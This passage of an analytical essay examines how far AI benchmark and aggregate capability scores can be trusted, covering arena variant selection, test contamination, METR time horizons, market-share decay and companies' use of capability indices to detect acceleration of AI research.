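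A rough calculation agrees with the lower figure. For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error of the score is about 347/√n points after n votes, or about 6 points after 3,000. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would on average score 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, above its true level. This advantage shrinks as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena points out that this difference is within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

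Variants that really differ pose another problem, because new votes will not remove the winner's advantage. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the arena's technical note, argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is right if the variant voters prefer is also better at other things, but Singh and colleagues have some evidence that it may not be. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge. That is a fair objection to the exact number, though ArenaHard results correlate closely with arena scores.

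LMArena has since promised that if a developer tests more than ten variants at once, it will mark the published score as provisional until the model has collected 2,000 new votes.

### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta combined selection with tuning for the grader in its Llama 4 entry. The arena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The arena added the publicly available version separately and changed its rules.

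Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This makes an aggregate score meaningless, because the average doesn't describe any single model that people can use.

### Why ImageNet's test set lasted so well

Experience with image recognition suggests that reusing a test need not do much harm. Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the public ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for years when *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced a new test set for each, built by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell clearly on the new images, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new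 one. Gains that came from adapting to the old test should have shrunk on new images. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images.

In theory, things could have gone much worse. If researchers choose 1,000 models in advance and test them on 10,000 questions, there is a 95% chance that every score is within 2.3 points of its true value:

largest error = √(ln(2k/0.05) / (2n))

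where k is the number of models and n the number of questions. The guarantee fails if people use earlier scores to design the next model. Take a test with 10,000 yes/no questions and submit 1,000 random answer sheets. Reverse every sheet that scores below 50%, then let all the sheets vote on each question. The combined sheet will get about 60% on this test and 50% on any other.

Developers train their models on other data and use the test mostly to decide which ideas to keep, and an idea that works on one set of photographs usually works on another. Their models also tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 1,000 similar models gives far fewer chances for a lucky high score than testing 1,000 random ones.

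This reassurance applies only partly to language models. The makers of image classifiers learned about the test through its scores, and one score on 1,000 questions carries at most about 10 bits of information. The answer key to 1,000 four-option questions contains 2,000 bits, and a model trained on a web page with the answers can learn them all at once.

The ImageNet models also learned from much the same training images, whereas language models differ in how much of a test they have seen, which can change their ranking. Math-Shepherd beat Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on GSM8K but lost to it by 7 on GSM1k. Most models with larger score gaps kept their order, so the ImageNet result roughly holds for large differences in ability.

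The developers of the model described in *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained it on benchmark test sets. It matched the best comparable models but did not far exceed them. The developers think the rest of the training data limits how much a model can memorise. Some scores also rose on benchmarks they had left out of the training data, in one case by up to 17 points. Training on one benchmark's test set may therefore raise scores on others, so a good result on a second benchmark does not prove that a model's training data were clean.

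### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions private prevents most contamination. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, publishes a leaderboard and a few examples but no live questions. The secrecy isn't complete, because testing a closed model requires sending the questions to its developer. A larger drawback is that independent reviewers can't check the questions for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified, as they can with a public test. Even with a private test, developers can train models on similar tasks and, if they may submit many variants, pick the best one.

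A private test can stay the same for years, which helps when comparing models across generations. But testers must run the older models on it before developers withdraw them.

LiveBench regularly replaces some of its questions, so a recent edition contains some that most models cannot have seen. But a model from 2024 and one from 2026 then answer different questions, so comparing them requires statistical linking or rerunning the older model, if it is still available.

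Testers don't have to write the questions for new exams such as the yearly AIME mathematics competition, and people take these exams under controlled conditions. But the difficulty varies from year to year, and each year's two AIME papers have only 30 questions in total. A score of 90% on those questions has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a change of a few points between the 2025 and 2026 exams could be due to chance or a difference in difficulty.

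Detection methods keep the old test and look for signs that a model has already seen its questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) compared the wording of 513 MMLU questions with other text, flagged 13.8% as contaminated, and estimated that this raised scores by 3 to 5 points, depending on the category. The highest rate, 66.7% in philosophy, probably rests on about nine questions, since the sample covers 57 subjects. Matching text also can't prove that a closed model trained on it.

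*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested for exposure differently, by checking whether models could fill in a missing part of a test item. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on questions from three existing benchmarks. This suggests the models had been exposed to the existing benchmarks, though the missing parts of those questions may have been easier to guess.

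Developers can check their training data for test questions before training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. *M-GATE* notes that nobody can undo contamination after training. Testers can drop the leaked questions, but if they drop different ones for each model, the scores no longer come from the same test.

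A matched copy of a benchmark partly solves the problem of comparing new models with withdrawn ones. A model that finished training before the original benchmark appeared can't have memorised it, so testers can keep its old score and give only the newer model the new questions. For example, they can compare GPT-3's GSM8K score with GPT-4's GSM1k score. The copy must be as hard as the original, and making GSM1k cost Scale AI about $180,000. Few people could write such a copy for research-level mathematics, and even fewer could check its difficulty by solving both versions.

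## Do aggregate scores predict anything outside the tests?

Psychologists say that a test has predictive validity when its scores forecast an outcome that wasn't used to calculate them, as LSAT scores forecast success at law school. Such forecasts can also give us reason to trust an aggregate benchmark score, especially when the outcome is unlike a benchmark. A model that does well on one coding test may do well on another only because the same training helps with both. Customers' spending is less like a benchmark, but customers also read leaderboards, so the scores may influence what they buy. The best outcome to predict would be finished work that somebody needed, but that is also the hardest to measure.

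### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

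chance of success = σ(b(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, b is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and the model typically finishes several times faster than a person. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

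Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

In its 2025 paper, Epoch AI tested whether its capability scale predicts these horizons. It fitted a straight line to a random 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked the line on the rest:

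ln(horizon in minutes) = 3.69C − 4.58

GPT-5's capability score C of 2.65 predicts a time horizon of about three hours, somewhat above METR's own figure. The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average time horizon for every model. GPQA Diamond alone had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, which means their predictions were worse than using the average.

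An R² of 0.85 could arise largely because both quantities rise with time. Suppose capability and the logarithm of the horizon each have a correlation of 0.95 with release date and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which gives an R² of 0.81. The comparison with single benchmarks is more informative, since their scores also rise with time, but each benchmark covers a different and often much smaller set of models. A stronger test would check whether the more capable of two models released in the same month also has the longer horizon.

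Epoch AI's random split also means that the line was tested only on models from the same period as those used to fit it. Predicting later models is harder, and enough time has passed to try it. If we start from GPT-5 in August 2025 and add Epoch AI's trend of 0.55 units a year, the formula gives a horizon of about 38 hours for November 2026. METR's figure is 27 hours, which is reasonably close for a quantity that grew more than tenfold over that period.

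But a forecaster could have done as well without the capability scale. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, extended the trend in time horizons and guessed that they would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her guess was much too low, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). So the forecast made with the capability scale supports the view that progress was steady, but it hardly shows that an aggregate score predicts better than the date alone.

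The horizon is also an imperfect measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely changed between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains, and a straight line between capability and log horizon can only be an approximation.

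Horizons for the best models are especially uncertain because METR has few very long tasks. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's (2026) analysis of its modelling assumptions suggests that noise in the human times may have inflated such estimates, and that a cut of about 30% may be justified, though it could not rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR had ignored people's failed attempts, and that counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast models improve than of how long a task any one model can handle.

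### Do buyers follow capability?

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can buy access to most companies' models and switch between them by changing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues used its weekly records from 2024 to 2026 to study how a model's market share changes after release. The model stays the same, so any loss of share must come from changes outside it.

The median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and price cuts explained almost none of it. The researchers account for this with a standard model of consumer choice, in which a model's share depends on its capability and price relative to the alternatives. If a model's own capability and price stay fixed, its share should shrink at the rate

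decay = β × g

where β is how strongly buyers respond to capability and g is the average growth in rivals' capability, with larger rivals counting for more. If β were 2 and rivals gained 0.035 units a week, for example, the model would lose about 7% of its share each week, which is roughly what frontier models lost. Zhang and colleagues estimated β separately and did not adjust it to match the decay. The formula predicted the average decay over 12 kinds of use, including in data they had held back.

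The average hides large differences between uses. In programming, which makes up half of the marketplace's classified traffic, a frontier model's share halved in about nine weeks. In role-play, halving took seven months, and in translation the share did not fall. Buyers of translation may find older models good enough, or the tests behind the capability estimate may not measure what makes a translation good. The market data can't show which explanation is right, but in either case a higher aggregate score did little to attract translation customers.

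A model's share measures its position relative to its rivals, so it can fall without the model becoming less useful. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than before.

The bigger problem is that the scores can influence demand directly, because buyers can read the same Artificial Analysis test results that Zhang and colleagues used to estimate capability. If developers switch models because of a leaderboard, scores will predict revenue even if the new model does no better work. The effect of capability stayed about the same when the researchers allowed for each company's brand and when they used different sets of benchmarks, which makes brand loyalty an unlikely explanation. Neither check shows whether buyers tested the models themselves. One way to find out would be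 to look at models whose scores later turned out to be inflated, which should have lost share unusually fast if customers had tested them.

OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. Large companies that have built and tested their software around one model probably switch more slowly, and the marketplace doesn't include them.

Prices may not offer another check. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year, while Zhu estimates that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40%. The entire difference comes from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the cumulative fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini appeared, and prices showed no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

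However, Zhu's index defines quality as benchmark capability, so it can't be used to test whether that definition is right. List prices also don't show what customers gained from a model. When Zhu tried to calculate prices per completed task instead of per token, the data did not establish that prices had fallen. A more capable model may write many more tokens for the same task, and the token counts covered too few models to be conclusive.

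### What happens when models do real work?

Unlike much paid work, most tests used to measure AI progress have answers that a program can check. Code can pass automatic tests and still need rewriting before anyone would accept it. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

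METR also found in 2025 that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools from early that year. The best models at the time had a horizon of about an hour, so a reader of the benchmark results would have expected the tools to save time. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how much today's agents would help the same people.

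Recent tests still show a gap between checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, one of the harder-to-score tasks, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

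In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company's own figures, agents were succeeding at harder tasks more often, and researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably would not keep up with these measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

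Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, in a November follow-up, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. An aggregate score gives each agent one number, so it can't predict this range within a single company without a measure of how hard each kind of work is.

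The 46% looks low next to METR's 27 hours, since a model with that horizon should complete well over half of all three-hour tasks. Part of the gap may come from how each organisation counts time. METR's figures are for people new to a project, such as contractors, and someone who already knows the code would be faster. If OpenAI's hours are for its own researchers, a three-hour task there might take one of METR's contractors a full day. OpenAI's tasks also depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and Udinmwen doesn't report that anyone selected them for having clear answers.

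*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger claim, using figures from OpenAI and Google. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and got 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and nine minutes. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when he compared each company's figure with an estimate for the matching model.

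Some of that discrepancy probably comes from Naam's conversion. His estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success seems well above anything METR has measured on public models, because METR's highest measured horizon in November, 27 hours, was for 50% success, and a model's horizon at 80% is always shorter. An 80% threshold is also hard to meet in real research. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, for instance because the idea being tested doesn't work, no model can have an 80% horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison. Even so, a ratio of 33 is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that a converted ECI score shouldn't be read as the length of a real job that a model can take over.

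### How developers use the index to look for acceleration

AI companies use aggregate scores to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes on the model's system card, Anthropic fitted its own version of the ECI to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then drew one line through the scores before a chosen model and another through the scores after it, and divided the second slope by the first.

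| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Progress sped up wherever Anthropic placed the break in the trend, but the size of the change varied greatly. The highest ratio is based on only the two months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Over so short a period, an error of three points in one model's score changes the yearly slope by about 18 points. Mythos Preview's score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, and other reasonable selections of tests would have emphasised different strengths. The speed-up could also be a false alarm, a risk that was high in Epoch AI's simulations.

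Even a correct slope shows only that models improved faster, not why. Anthropic attributed the rise to advances by its human researchers, but more computing power or better training data could also have produced the same scores.

The company's earlier risk report, from February 2026, relied instead on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff. A review by METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier work by METR had shown that people answer such questions poorly. The review also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. An index of test scores avoids the weaknesses of a survey, though it measures less directly how much AI helps researchers.

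Anthropic later gave METR access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. The slope of Anthropic's index had risen by a factor of about 1.9 when unreleased models were included, compared with 1.7 in an earlier system card. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

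Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index is therefore the most visible part of the public case for acceleration, although METR relied more on other evidence.

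In October, by contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, and said that humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also included an "OpenAI ECI" among its measures of research output, alongside lines of code changed and experiments run.

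Google and Anthropic may both be right about their own research, but their slopes can't be compared because each company fits its index to tests that others can't see. Running a shared set of private tests on all the companies' internal models would make the comparison possible, but it would reveal unreleased models to whoever runs the tests.

### Scores in official statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks software prices in its consumer price index by following the same products over time, without adjusting for quality. According to Zhu, the economists Makridis and Brynjolfsson have proposed experimental measures that would use benchmark scores to make that adjustment. The estimated fall in AI prices would then depend on which benchmarks the statisticians trusted, as it did when Zhu removed six suspect ones from the scale.

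Statisticians who compile national accounts face a related question about how long a trained model keeps its value. They write software off over three to five years, which implies a loss of 33% to 55% a year, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier model loses 96% a year. That estimate comes from revenue shares, so statisticians could use it without relying on any benchmark. They would need capability scores only to predict how fast the next models will lose value, and the translation results show that such a prediction can fail completely for a particular use.
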